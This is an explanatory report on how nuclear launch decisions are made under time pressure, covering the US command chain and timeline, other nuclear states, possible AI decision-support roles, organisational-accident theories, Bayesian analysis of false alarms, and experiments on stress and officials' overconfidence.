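# Cognitive biases and organisational routines in nuclear decision-making under stress

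## Who decides in a nuclear crisis, how fast and by what procedures

Nuclear decision-making means detecting a possible nuclear attack, judging whether it is real and choosing a response. A small number of people do this under time pressure and written rules, and errors can come from their judgement or from the rules. During one exercise, staff at US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, mistakenly sent out a practice launch order as a real one, according to Blair (2019) in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*.

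A bias is a systematic error of judgement. It goes in the same direction each time, like the error of a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy. If the scale's readings jumped about, the error would be random. Someone who is regularly 90 per cent sure but right only 60 per cent of the time has a bias called overconfidence. Psychologists would say this person is poorly calibrated, meaning their confidence doesn't match how often they are right.

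A procedure is a written rule for what to do in a given situation, such as the checklist a missile crew works through before a launch. A routine is what an organisation's members repeatedly do in practice. The two can match, as when a crew follows its checklist exactly in a simulated launch. The US Air Force runs such a simulation about twice a year in its land-based missile force to check that equipment and personnel are ready, according to Eurasia Review's *Simulated Launch Tests Validate Land-Based U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (2026). Routine can also differ from procedure. Under the written procedure, a suspected attack sets off a formal emergency conference, but Blair noted that a head of Strategic Command on good terms with the president might just ring the president's mobile phone.

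### The American chain, minute by minute

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, covers the people, procedures, sensors and communications used to warn, direct and restrain nuclear forces. Many writers shorten the name to "nuclear command and control", although American doctrine uses that phrase only for the president's exercise of authority over the weapons. American NC3 consists of about 250 separate systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Blair's timeline shows how NC3 would operate in one case, in which Russia fires land-based missiles that take about half an hour to arrive.

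| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of the rising missiles |
| 4 | Warning crews report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and dial in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
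| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president names an option and proves their identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room writes and sends the order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, then aim and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

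American submarines would start firing at 35 to 40 minutes. Bombers would need eight hours or more.

In early warning, satellites, radars and their crews detect and assess a possible missile attack. The US Department of Defense, in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* (2020), divides this into four steps. Sensors collect data, staff combine the data with intelligence, and crews then check what their screens show by talking to the sensor sites. Finally, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, assesses how likely it is that North America is under attack. The official description includes the commander's own judgement in that assessment, so the warning depends partly on fallible human judgement before anyone asks the president to decide.

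The main safeguard at this stage is the two-sensor rule (officially "dual phenomenology"), which requires two physically different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. A fault that affects an infrared satellite is unlikely to affect a radar at the same moment. But the Department of Defense publicly says only that two independent sources "help clarify the operational situation", which does not forbid a launch without both. In Blair's timeline, the radars start to report at minute 10, after the president has heard the options. So even under a strict rule against launching on one kind of sensor, a warning from that one kind could still lead officials to convene the conference and give the president a list of strikes.

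The secretaries of defence and state, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and several others are supposed to join the conference, but they speak only if the president asks them something. Blair (2018) reports in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that, over roughly a decade of exercises and real missile launches by North Korea and others, key advisers often missed the conference because notification did not reach them in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

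The president chooses from an option menu, a set of prepared courses of action. It travels in the "football", a satchel that a military aide keeps close to the president, and includes a one-page graphic of the main options. The Congressional Research Service notes that a president with enough time could ask for something else. In September 2026, the Pentagon official Elbridge Colby told senators that his department was increasing the options available to the president, according to testimony published in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026). Additional options may include a better one, but they also give the president more to take in.

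Very little can stop a launch once the choice is made. The order is shorter than a tweet and contains the plan, the start time and the codes that crews use to check the message and unlock their weapons. Strategic Command could try to send a termination order, but Blair thought it would almost certainly arrive too late.

### Thirty minutes, or fifteen

Blair's timeline gives the president seven minutes to think. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it at less than ten. Wright (2017), in *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, also arrived at fewer than ten, after a briefing of perhaps less than a minute, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allowed "at best 2-3 minutes". Each figure is what remains of 30 minutes after the analyst subtracts the time needed to recognise the attack and to get the missiles away. Because so little time remains, small differences in the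 estimates for those other steps change the president's share by a large proportion.

A missile from a submarine close to the American coast arrives in about 15 minutes. Blair's timeline does not cover that case, but its figures would leave the president almost no time to deliberate. Ten minutes pass before deliberation begins, and almost five more pass between the president's choice and the first missile leaving its silo. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, puts the launch process for land-based missiles at only two minutes, which would still leave the president only about three minutes to decide.

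So the earlier steps have to take less time. Blair wrote that in some high-threat situations the briefing may last as little as 30 seconds and the president may have to decide in six minutes or less. Staff also have to start the process sooner, when they know less about what they are looking at.

The time pressure comes from launch on warning (the United States calls it "launch under attack"), the policy of firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. Missiles in silos cannot move, and an attack could destroy them along with the means of sending orders. Submarines at sea do not have this problem. Wright pointed out that they now carry most deployed American nuclear weapons, and concluded that deterrence no longer needs a quick launch.

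Defenders of launch on warning, whose case the Congressional Research Service summarises, argue that it is only an option. A president can wait for better information, and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out Russian attack. Critics doubt that a president would still be free to wait once the process was running. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair called this "jamming" the president, and said that exercises still rehearsed it. His account needs some caution, because he wanted launch on warning abolished and outsiders cannot inspect the exercises. But his claim is about routine, so the president's formal right to wait does not refute it.

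### Who may order and who can fire

The American president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and may take advice but needs nobody's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but the CRS expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and an amended order more often than to refusal. Sources disagree about whether the order goes through the defence secretary. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) quotes a senior Pentagon official who testified that it does, and William Perry, a former defence secretary, who says that it need not.

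The president has the authority to order a launch but cannot physically carry one out. Below the president, the two-person rule requires at least two people to act together at each sensitive step. Launching a land-based missile normally takes four officers in two separate underground capsules, all turning keys at the same time, although in some circumstances two officers in one capsule can launch up to 50 missiles. A submarine launch takes four people. The political scientist Peter Feaver told PBS that no second person has to approve the president's order. The two-person rule is therefore a good defence against a rogue crew but does little to stop a president who orders a launch in error.

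Feaver calls the underlying problem the "always/never" dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always fire when the proper authority orders it and never fire otherwise, and most measures that help meet one requirement make the other harder to meet.

Alert levels set how ready forces are to act. The United States grades its general readiness on the five-step DEFCON scale, from 5 in normal peacetime to 1 at maximum readiness, and individual forces have their own alert states. A higher alert puts loaded bombers on standby. It can also change how crews treat an order. Blair wrote that if a launch order came without any earlier rise in alert, submarines would surface to confirm that it was valid. After a rise in alert, crews no longer have that reason to check. Leaders who raise the alert as a precaution or a signal may therefore remove this check without realising it.

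### Other nuclear-armed states

Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, found no single model for deciding on nuclear use among the nine nuclear-armed states. France and Russia come closest to the American model. Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel lean towards collective decisions, even where the prime minister has final legal authority. In Pakistan, a committee of ministers and senior officers seeks consensus but can decide by majority vote if it does not reach one. North Korean law allows only the supreme commander, Kim Jong Un, to order the use of nuclear weapons.

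In Russia the president decides, but the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff help to prepare the authorisation, and outsiders do not know whether either could block it. Russia also has Perimetr, a last-resort system for sending a launch order if an attack has cut off the leadership. It works only if someone has switched it on, nuclear explosions have hit Russian territory and all contact with the leaders has been lost, and a launch still requires human action.

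China's nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission under Xi Jinping, its only civilian member in 2019. Until then, China had kept its warheads apart from its missiles, which rules out a launch within minutes. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) assesses that China is now working towards an "early warning counterstrike", much like launch on warning. China's satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre in three to four minutes, and ground radars can probably corroborate the alert. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, interprets this as a system that works much like the American and Russian ones. If he is right, Chinese leaders will have as little time to decide as their American and Russian counterparts.

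Much of this is based on limited evidence. Lewis and Tertrais could say little about how an Israeli order would be transmitted beyond a probable two-person rule, and they relied on unnamed sources for some points about Britain and Pakistan.

### Where AI could enter the chain

A decision support system is software that informs or advises a human, who still makes the decision. Examples include a satnav and a program that uses radar tracks to predict where warheads will land. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, like a driver who follows the satnav onto a closed road. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired general Shanahan (2025) regards this bias as a particular danger under time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress, conditions that describe minutes 4 to 17 fairly well. Algorithm aversion, the opposite mistake,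 means rejecting a machine's output when it deserves trust. An example is a shop manager who drops a sales forecasting program after one bad forecast, although the program is still more accurate than the manager's own guesses.

AI could classify sensor signals by estimating whether an infrared flash or radar track comes from a missile, a decoy or a fault. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI in warning systems to cut false positives and speed up confirmation. Engineers can test such a classifier on recorded missile tests and space launches, but they have no recording of a real nuclear attack to test it on.

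Intelligence-fusion software combines satellite and radar data with intelligence reports and live communications into one picture for commanders. If a model merges the satellite and radar data before any human has seen them separately, the crew may believe it has two independent confirmations when it has only one model's output.

A language model, an AI system trained on text that can answer questions and recommend actions, could draft the assessment or the options. Its errors would be hard to spot in six minutes, especially if it left out an option. Shanahan worries most that analysts outside nuclear command will use a language model and that their work will feed into nuclear planning without anyone telling the leader that a model was used. All three uses would formally preserve human control, the principle that a person, not a machine, decides on the use of nuclear weapons. Public information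 on how much of this any government has installed is incomplete.

### What outsiders can know

Nobody has ever observed a nuclear exchange. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, when no other state had nuclear weapons, and no leader since is known to have had to decide how to respond to incoming warheads. Governments keep their war plans and most exercise records secret. The closest available evidence comes from near misses, such as the false attack warnings of the Cold War, but Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, acknowledge a long-running argument over which incidents count as near misses. Simulations cannot replace the missing cases because, according to Shanahan, no current model or simulation captures the whole of nuclear command and control in a real crisis.

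The information that does become public tends to be fragmentary. Blair's account of a practice order sent out as a real one is a single parenthesis in a footnote, with no date and no description of what the crews did when they received it.

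## Theories of how personal bias and organisational routine combine

Few nuclear crises are on record, so researchers have borrowed most of their theory from other subjects, such as the psychology of judgement and the study of bureaucracies and power station accidents. Most of these theories explain either how individuals go wrong or how organisations do. A nuclear crisis involves both, because a leader has to judge a situation that large organisations have already shaped.

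### Why routines shape what leaders decide

Analysts usually explain a government's action by identifying what the government wanted and showing that the action was a sensible way to get it. The political scientist Graham Allison called this the rational actor model, or Model I. He added two alternatives in a 1969 article and then in *Essence of Decision* (1971), both about the Cuban Missile Crisis. In Model II, the organisational process model, policy is the output of large organisations doing what they already know how to do. In Model III, it is the result of bargaining among officials.

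Allison's Model II starts from the fact that no leader can watch every problem, so governments divide problems among organisations, with one handling diplomacy and another air defence. To get hundreds of people to act together, each organisation writes procedures and rehearses them in bundles that Allison called programs. He compared a program to a play in American football. The quarterback can call a play, but he can't invent a new one for eleven players on the spot. An organisation has only a few programs, written for the situations it expected. When something else happens, it runs the closest one.

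Routines therefore determine what information reaches a leader and when, what options the leader is offered, and what soldiers and officials do once the leader has chosen.

Pearl Harbor, one of Allison's examples, fits well with his rule of prediction that an organisation will do tomorrow roughly what it is doing today. By 7 December 1941 Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, had received a war warning, a report of an unusual change in Japanese codes and word that the local Japanese consul was burning papers. A rational actor with that information would have moved the fleet out of the harbour and put patrols in the air, but the navy did the same as the day before.

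He also thought the chance of a nuclear attack depended less on the balance of forces than on who could physically fire the weapons and what the forces did when they went on alert. As a warning, he cited Russia in 1914. By his account, the tsar could order only full mobilisation or none, because the army had no program for a partial one, and did not understand that full mobilisation meant war.

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, accepted part of this picture but thought Allison had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Simple rules can produce complex behaviour. Suppose an agency computes each decision from the one before, using the rule *next x* = 3.7 × *x* × (1 − *x*). If the first value is 0.4, the next five are 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913. The series looks random, although the rule involves no chance.

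Their point about large rulebooks is closer to nuclear practice. Two rules may apply at once, or a rule's condition may be so vague that nobody can say beforehand which events meet it. An outsider could have the whole rulebook and still not know which rule a crew will follow. A nuclear rival may therefore do something surprising even when it follows its procedures exactly.

Bendor and Hammond also denied that organisations are as limited as the people in them. An organisation can split a problem and work on the parts simultaneously, or it can have several teams attempt the same job, as the US Navy did with a key component of its Polaris missile. If each of *n* teams succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For four teams with a 60 per cent chance each, this is about 97 per cent. The formula holds only if the teams succeed or fail independently,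 so four teams that all rely on the same faulty part are no more likely to succeed than one.

This dispute is partly about what to compare organisations with. Allison compared them with a perfectly rational leader, which makes any routine look like an obstacle. Herbert Simon, whose work on the limits of human reasoning Allison drew on, compared them with ordinary people and thought that routines freed people to attend to whatever was new. Bendor and Hammond sided with Simon. They asked how well the United States could have run its 1962 blockade of Cuba if everyone had had to invent the procedures on the spot. Their comparison seems fairer for a president with seven minutes to think, since nobody could assess a missile attack in that time without routines.

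Other critics asked whether leaders are as trapped as Model II implies. Krasner, in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, objected early on to the picture of a president surrounded by hostile departments, since presidents choose the people who run them. David Welch, in a 1992 retrospective in *International Security* that Hoyt (2000) counts among the high-profile critiques, asked how tightly routines bind leaders in practice. Allison and Philip Zelikow revised the book in 1999 and renamed Model II "organizational behavior", but Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that some of the conceptual problems remained. These criticisms still allow the more modest claim that routines shape the facts and options that reach a leader, though not always predictably, and that leaders can sometimes override those routines.

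### How people judge when they cannot calculate

Model II explains little about how the person at the top thinks. John Steinbruner, a political scientist who also wrote on nuclear command, addressed this in *The Cybernetic Theory of Decision* (1974). He argued that people with hard problems mostly don't calculate, but behave more like a thermostat. A thermostat tracks the temperature and turns the heating on when the temperature drops, without forecasting the weather or weighing comfort against fuel bills. An official likewise watches a few indicators and has a response ready for each.

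Steinbruner expected people in uncertain situations to settle on one interpretation and treat it as certain, instead of considering several and assigning each a probability. He also thought that senior leaders, who rarely have a settled view of their own on technical matters, tend to swing between the views of their advisers. This tendency matters if the president's only adviser on the call is the head of Strategic Command. The theory is testable in principle, because someone who calculates should change course when the probabilities change, while an official who behaves as Steinbruner described will carry on until one of the indicators they watch changes.

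In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis argued that people see an opponent's behaviour as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is. In Allison's terms, they apply Model I to their opponents. If a foreign aircraft crosses the border, they look for a purpose behind it and give too little weight to the possibility of a navigation error or a local commander following standing orders. They overlook muddle in the other government even though they know from experience how muddled their own can be.

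Mistaking an opponent's muddle for preparations to attack is understandable, because opponents do sometimes plan attacks, and a leader who dismisses real preparations could lose the war on the first day. Historians need records from both sides to show that the mistake is a bias rather than random error, but governments seldom release them.

Fear may strengthen these habits. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that individuals, groups and organisations respond to threat in similar ways. They take in less information through fewer channels, and control moves up to fewer people. Both changes push them towards their most practised response, which may suit a threat they trained for but may be wrong for a new one, however well they carry it out. The American launch procedure concentrates control in one person even before a threat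 arises.

It is unclear how far to trust this theory. Staw and colleagues built it entirely from existing research, including mid-century experiments on stress. More than four decades later, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) found it popular but little developed, and called for work on which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions. *Organizing For Resilience* (Sutcliffe and Vogus, 2003) criticised scholars for writing as if rigidity were inevitable. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (Plotnick and Turoff, 2009) argued that it can be reduced, for example with the crew training that airlines use. Nuclear planners should probably expect some rigidity but not assume that every crew will freeze.

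### Whether organisations can prevent their own accidents

Routines can cause trouble even when everyone follows them, and they can also fail. In *Normal accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow examined what happens when several small failures coincide. He argued that some technologies are so complex that we should regard serious accidents as a normal feature of them. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that operators can't foresee or, for a critical period, understand. In a tightly coupled system there is little slack, so one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. Perrow thought that a system with both properties would have a major accident sooner or later, however careful its staff were. Adding safety devices doesn't necessarily help, because many accidents have begun in a safety device.

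Another group of researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers, and reached more hopeful conclusions. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the conditions this school considers important, including backup channels, a strong safety culture, constant training and learning from near misses. People close to a danger also need the authority to respond to it quickly.

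Nuclear forces train constantly, but letting a submarine captain fire on his own judgement would violate the "never" half of Feaver's always/never dilemma, which requires that weapons never be used without authorisation. Feaver distinguished two ways of dealing with the dilemma. Under assertive control, leaders keep tight hold of both the authority and the physical means to launch. This guards against an unauthorised launch, but an attack that kills the leaders might also prevent retaliation. Under delegative control, local commanders can fire, which makes retaliation more certain but mistakes more likely.

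A state can also switch between the two. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* suggests that some states may change their arrangements as a crisis unfolds, to make sure their weapons work when they most need them. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, noted that the most direct attempts to explain such arrangements were still the frameworks of Feaver and of the political scientist Scott Sagan, both from just after the Cold War. In a separate essay, Arceneaux argued that states endanger stability if they delegate the ability to fire early in a crisis. If Staw and colleagues are right about threat, local commanders will also take in the least information at that point.

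Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubted that the high-reliability findings are much use for complex, high-risk systems. One reason to share their doubt is that a reliable system can be unsafe. A missile force that fires on every valid order is very reliable, but it will also fire when the order is a mistake.

Sagan tested the two schools against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear weapons because they should be an easy case for the high-reliability school and a hard one for Perrow. The organisations in charge had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. Sagan still found records of a series of close calls in formerly classified archives.

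*Limits of safety*, a conference paper, gives three reasons why such organisations are less safe than they look. Extra safety devices often introduce hidden common-mode failures, in which one fault disables several safeguards that were supposed to be separate. Tight coupling makes failures spread. Members' parochial interests also hinder learning, as when a unit keeps quiet about a near miss to avoid blame. The first reason is a good objection to relying on the 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ formula, because safeguards that share a fault aren't independent.

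The fact that none of the close calls ended in an accidental nuclear war supports the high-reliability school less than it seems to. Even if the risk of such a war were 4 per cent every year, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of going 75 years without one. But the close calls don't prove Perrow right either, because in each of them one safeguard failed and something else stopped the accident. It would help to know how many safeguards remained when each incident ended, and whether incidents became rarer as the organisations gained experience. Sagan's evidence does count heavily against the idea that good management had made the danger negligible.

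### Six ways judgement and routine can interact

Allison and Jervis together suggest the first interaction, in which a routine produces an event and a foreign leader reads it as a signal. The Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russian warning crews in 1995 is a well-known example. Records showing that leaders usually considered a routine explanation for such ambiguous events early and gave it fair weight would be evidence against this mechanism.

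The second explanation concerns a single government, where reporting rules can filter evidence towards what superiors expect. Staff have to leave most of what they know out of a report, and the people who decide what to leave out know what the leader asked for but rarely what the leader is worried about. If a leader who fears an attack asks for signs of one, the reports will contain them, and the leader will feel better informed. This explanation would be doubtful if the archives showed that unwelcome or reassuring reports reached superiors as quickly and as often as the reports they expected.

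Procedures also determine which options a leader can choose from, as they did for the tsar in 1914. A leader's bias can then only affect the choice among those options. This limit would matter much less than Allison thought if leaders in real crises or realistic exercises regularly asked for options nobody had prepared and got them in time to use them.

A fourth interaction is that procedures leave people less time to think. Unal and colleagues write that people in a crisis fall back on mental shortcuts and gut feeling, and a launch timetable gives them little chance to do anything else. An experiment could help test this by comparing the decisions of people given six minutes with those of people given thirty. If both groups made the same mistakes, the short timetable would not be the cause.

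Fifth, a person may depart from procedure. In the best-known case, a Soviet officer in 1983 relied on his own judgement to report a satellite warning as a false alarm. Unal and colleagues cite an earlier Chatham House study that found human judgement had often averted nuclear incidents, and that "sloppy practices", which are also departures from procedure, had often caused them. Famous cases can't show whether departures help on balance, because people remember the ones that averted disaster and don't record the ones that had no effect. The claim that departures help would be wrong if a full count found that they did more harm than good.

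Finally, a routine can correct a person's error by requiring a second officer to agree with the first officer's judgement or a second sensor to confirm it. Most safeguards rely on this interaction. This theory would look doubtful if the second officer nearly always agreed with the first, even when the first was wrong.

With all six interactions to choose from, an analyst can explain almost any outcome after the fact. When a crew follows procedure, the analyst can attribute a disaster to a routine that was too rigid, or a good outcome to a routine that corrected somebody's error. The list is useful only if the analyst says in advance which interaction to expect and under what conditions.

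### What an alarm is worth, in numbers

Some of these interactions can be put into figures. The ones below are illustrative and do not describe any real warning system.

A hypothetical sensor classifies events such as rocket launches and flashes of sunlight on cloud. It detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of harmless events. If one event in 100,000 is an attack in peacetime, ten million events include 100 attacks, of which the sensor detects 99. The 9,999,900 harmless events produce about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm therefore has a 99 in 10,099 chance of being real, or about 1 per cent, even though the sensor is very good.

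Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same answer more briefly. The odds of an attack after the alarm are the odds before it, called the prior, multiplied by 0.99 / 0.001, which is 990. In a crisis the prior might rise to one in 100, and the same alarm would then mean a 91 per cent chance of attack.

| Situation | Events that are attacks | False alarm rate | Chance that the warning is real |
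|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Crisis | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 91% |
| Crisis with more confusing activity | 1 in 100 | 1% | 50% |
| Peacetime, two independent sensors both give the alarm | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% each | 91% |

Personal bias enters through the prior, which is the probability of an attack before the warning arrives. Nobody can measure it in a real crisis, so leaders have to judge it. If the true figure is one in 10,000 but a frightened leader thinks it is one in 100, then after the warning the leader will be 91 per cent sure that the attack is real, when the chance is 9 per cent.

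Organisational routines affect the false alarm rate. In a crisis, forces on both sides fly more sorties and move more missiles, and some of that activity may look like an attack. If this raises the false alarm rate to 1 per cent, there is only an even chance that an alarm signals a real attack. A leader who has raised the prior probability of attack for the crisis but still assumes the sensor's peacetime false alarm rate will be far too confident that an alarm is real.

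The benefit of the two-sensor rule depends on the sensors being independent. In the last row of the table, which assumes they are, a second alarm raises the chance that an attack is under way from 1 per cent to 91 per cent. If both sensors respond to the same flash, the chance stays at 1 per cent.

The same goes for a human check. Suppose an operator who examines each alarm independently rejects 95 per cent of the false ones. If the operator instead follows the screen nine times in ten and examines only one alarm in ten, the share rejected falls to 0.1 × 95 per cent, or 9.5 per cent. Of the 10,000 false alarms in the peacetime example, the independent operator lets 500 through and the one who mostly follows the screen lets 9,050 through.

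On the generous assumption that neither operator ever rejects a real attack, a warning passed by the independent operator has about a 17 per cent chance of being real. A warning passed by the other operator has a 1.1 per cent chance, hardly more than the alarm had on its own. In both cases the president would hear that a trained officer had checked and confirmed the warning.

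## Measurements of judgement under stress and of officials' overconfidence

A frightened leader may overestimate the chance of an attack. Researchers can't make volunteers believe that missiles are on the way, so they measure the effects of milder stress in laboratories. Other studies have measured how well national security officials judge probabilities in calm conditions.

### What laboratory stress does to judgement

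Acute stress is a person's immediate response to a threat or challenge. The body releases adrenaline and noradrenaline first and cortisol a little later. Experimenters usually induce acute stress with cold, embarrassment or both. In one standard test, a volunteer holds a hand in ice water for up to three minutes while an experimenter films them and makes critical remarks. In another, the Trier Social Stress Test, the volunteer gives a speech at a mock job interview and does arithmetic in front of a jury that shows no reaction. A control group does a harmless version, such as holding a hand in lukewarm water with nobody watching.

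Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023) used the ice water test in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?* and checked that it caused stress. In their first experiment, average systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) rose from 117 to 136 during the test. Participants rated its stressfulness at 48 out of 100, compared with 1 for the lukewarm water. Cortisol was no higher than in the control group just after the test, but it was clearly higher 20 minutes later, when the researchers began the next task.

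In Blair's timeline, the president chooses within about 13 minutes of first hearing of the attack, which could be before cortisol peaks. Experiments with that delay therefore test a later stage of the stress response than the one in which a president would decide, unless the crisis had already been frightening for some time.

Stress affects thinking less dramatically than the popular picture of panic suggests. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, cite a 2016 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) as evidence that stress impairs cognitive control, roughly the ability to keep to a task and resolve a conflict between two responses. They also cite a 2017 experiment in which stressed people could still exert that control when told to. A checklist is a similar instruction, so a good procedure might offset some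 of the harm, though a simple laboratory task is very different from following a procedure in a crisis. In a 2009 experiment that Forbes and colleagues describe, stress made men take more risks and women fewer, so it does not push everybody towards risk, and an average over both sexes would hide the difference.

Forbes and colleagues' own analysis dealt with impatience, which experimenters measure by offering people a choice such as €20 now or €40 in a month. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies had linked stress to a much stronger preference for the immediate sum, but most of those studies had not put anyone under stress, and some relied on questionnaires about stress in people's lives. Forbes and colleagues pooled 11 experiments, all of which put participants under stress. The average difference between stressed and unstressed people was −0.18 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence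 interval from −0.57 to 0.20. They concluded that there was no overall effect because the interval includes zero, but it also includes effects of moderate size, so stress may still affect impatience.

### Whether stress drives people back to habit

If stress made people fall back on habit, a frightened officer would tend to do what he or she had been trained to do, and personal stress would lead directly to organisational routine. Staw and colleagues' theory of threat rigidity predicts something similar. In this research, though, a habit is narrower than a routine. It is a response that a cue triggers whether or not the person still wants the result, as when a driver who has changed jobs still takes the turning for the old office. Psychologists contrast it with goal-directed behaviour, which changes when the person stops wanting the result.

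Schwabe and Wolf (2009), in *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans*, used food to test whether stress makes people act out of habit. Volunteers learned which symbols were most likely to bring them a sip of chocolate milk or orange juice. They then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full, so that one of the two flavours lost its appeal. When they chose between the symbols again, they received neither drink and had to rely on memory. Unstressed people chose the symbol for the unwanted flavour less often. People who had gone through the ice water test before learning kept choosing it, which Schwabe and Wolf interpreted as habit. In 2010 they gave the ice water test after the meal instead and got the same result.

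Smeets and colleagues repeated both experiments as exactly as they could, with help from the original lead author, larger samples and a preregistered plan. Stress made no difference in either the first experiment (80 people) or the second (95 people). But even the unstressed people showed no clear preference for the flavour they hadn't just eaten, so there was no goal-directed behaviour for stress to disrupt. The meal may have been part of the problem, because in the first experiment it put people off both drinks about equally. In the second it put them off the intended drink, but they still didn't clearly avoid it. These replications show that the original result is hard to reproduce, but they can't show that stress has no effect on habit.

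Buabang, Boddez and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes in Food Consumption Under Stress*, used a stronger method, making one of the drinks taste foul. This time both the control group and the stressed group behaved in a goal-directed way. Overall, people chose the symbol for the foul drink 62 per cent of the time and the symbol for the other drink 72 per cent of the time, and stress did not significantly change the gap.

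Buabang and colleagues suggest that stress changes what people want. Someone who is full of chocolate may still want chocolate milk for comfort after a bad experience, which would have looked like habit in the original experiment. A foul-tasting drink would not offer that comfort. Buabang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and their sample was small. Of the 158 people who finished, they excluded 90 for disliking a drink or failing to learn the task. With the remaining 68, they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, so they could have missed it.

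The most convincing negative result comes from Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*. They tested 129 people with two kinds of stress, the mock interview and ice water combined with arithmetic. Over 784 trials, participants earned money or avoided losing it by pressing a particular key for each picture. They then had to follow a rule under which the drilled key was sometimes wrong. People were slower and made more mistakes when the rule and the habit conflicted, which showed that the drill had worked. Stress did not worsen this interference, and the data were about five times as likely if stress had no effect as if it had one. Zwosta and colleagues pointed out that Schwabe and Wolf's effect had appeared only in the first trials after training, before participants realised that the drinks had stopped.

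Some findings still favour the claim. Meier, Staresina and Schwabe, in *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning*, had 58 people play a trading game after a mock job interview or a harmless task. Late in the game, but not early on, the stressed players more often made a trade that had become worthless. In recordings of the brain's electrical activity, patterns linked to the result of a choice also grew weaker in the stressed players, and by the end patterns linked to the response were stronger than in the control group. *Simultaneous Glucocorticoid and Noradrenergic Activity Disrupts the Neural Basis of Goal-Directed Action* (Schwabe, Tegenthoff and colleagues, 2012) attributes the shift to noradrenaline and stress hormones such as cortisol acting together. Other researchers found the shift only in people with a strong cortisol response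 or poor working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Zwosta and colleagues looked for a link with cortisol response and found none, but they did not measure working memory.

*Experimentally induced and real-world anxiety have no demonstrable effect on goal-directed behaviour* offered another reason for the conflict. Of the six studies it counted, three had found an effect of stress, and all three had combined ice water with an audience. Other results do not fit this explanation. Smeets and Buabang both used ice water with an audience and found no effect, while Meier and her co-authors found one with a mock interview.

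Stress probably does not make people in general revert to habit, but it may do so in some people or for behaviour they have practised at length. The second possibility matters more for missile crews, because they train extensively. The link between crisis and routine does not depend on whether stress has this effect, because the organisations Allison described would run their existing programs even if everyone in them were calm.

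### How sure officials are and how often they are right

Officials also make errors when they are calm. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners while they studied at four defence colleges. Each estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, giving 63,130 judgements in all.

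Statements that the officials rated 90 per cent likely were true only 57 to 58 per cent of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were also overconfident when they gave their estimates in words rather than numbers, as 32 per cent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. They were even more overconfident on a smaller set of questions about future events.

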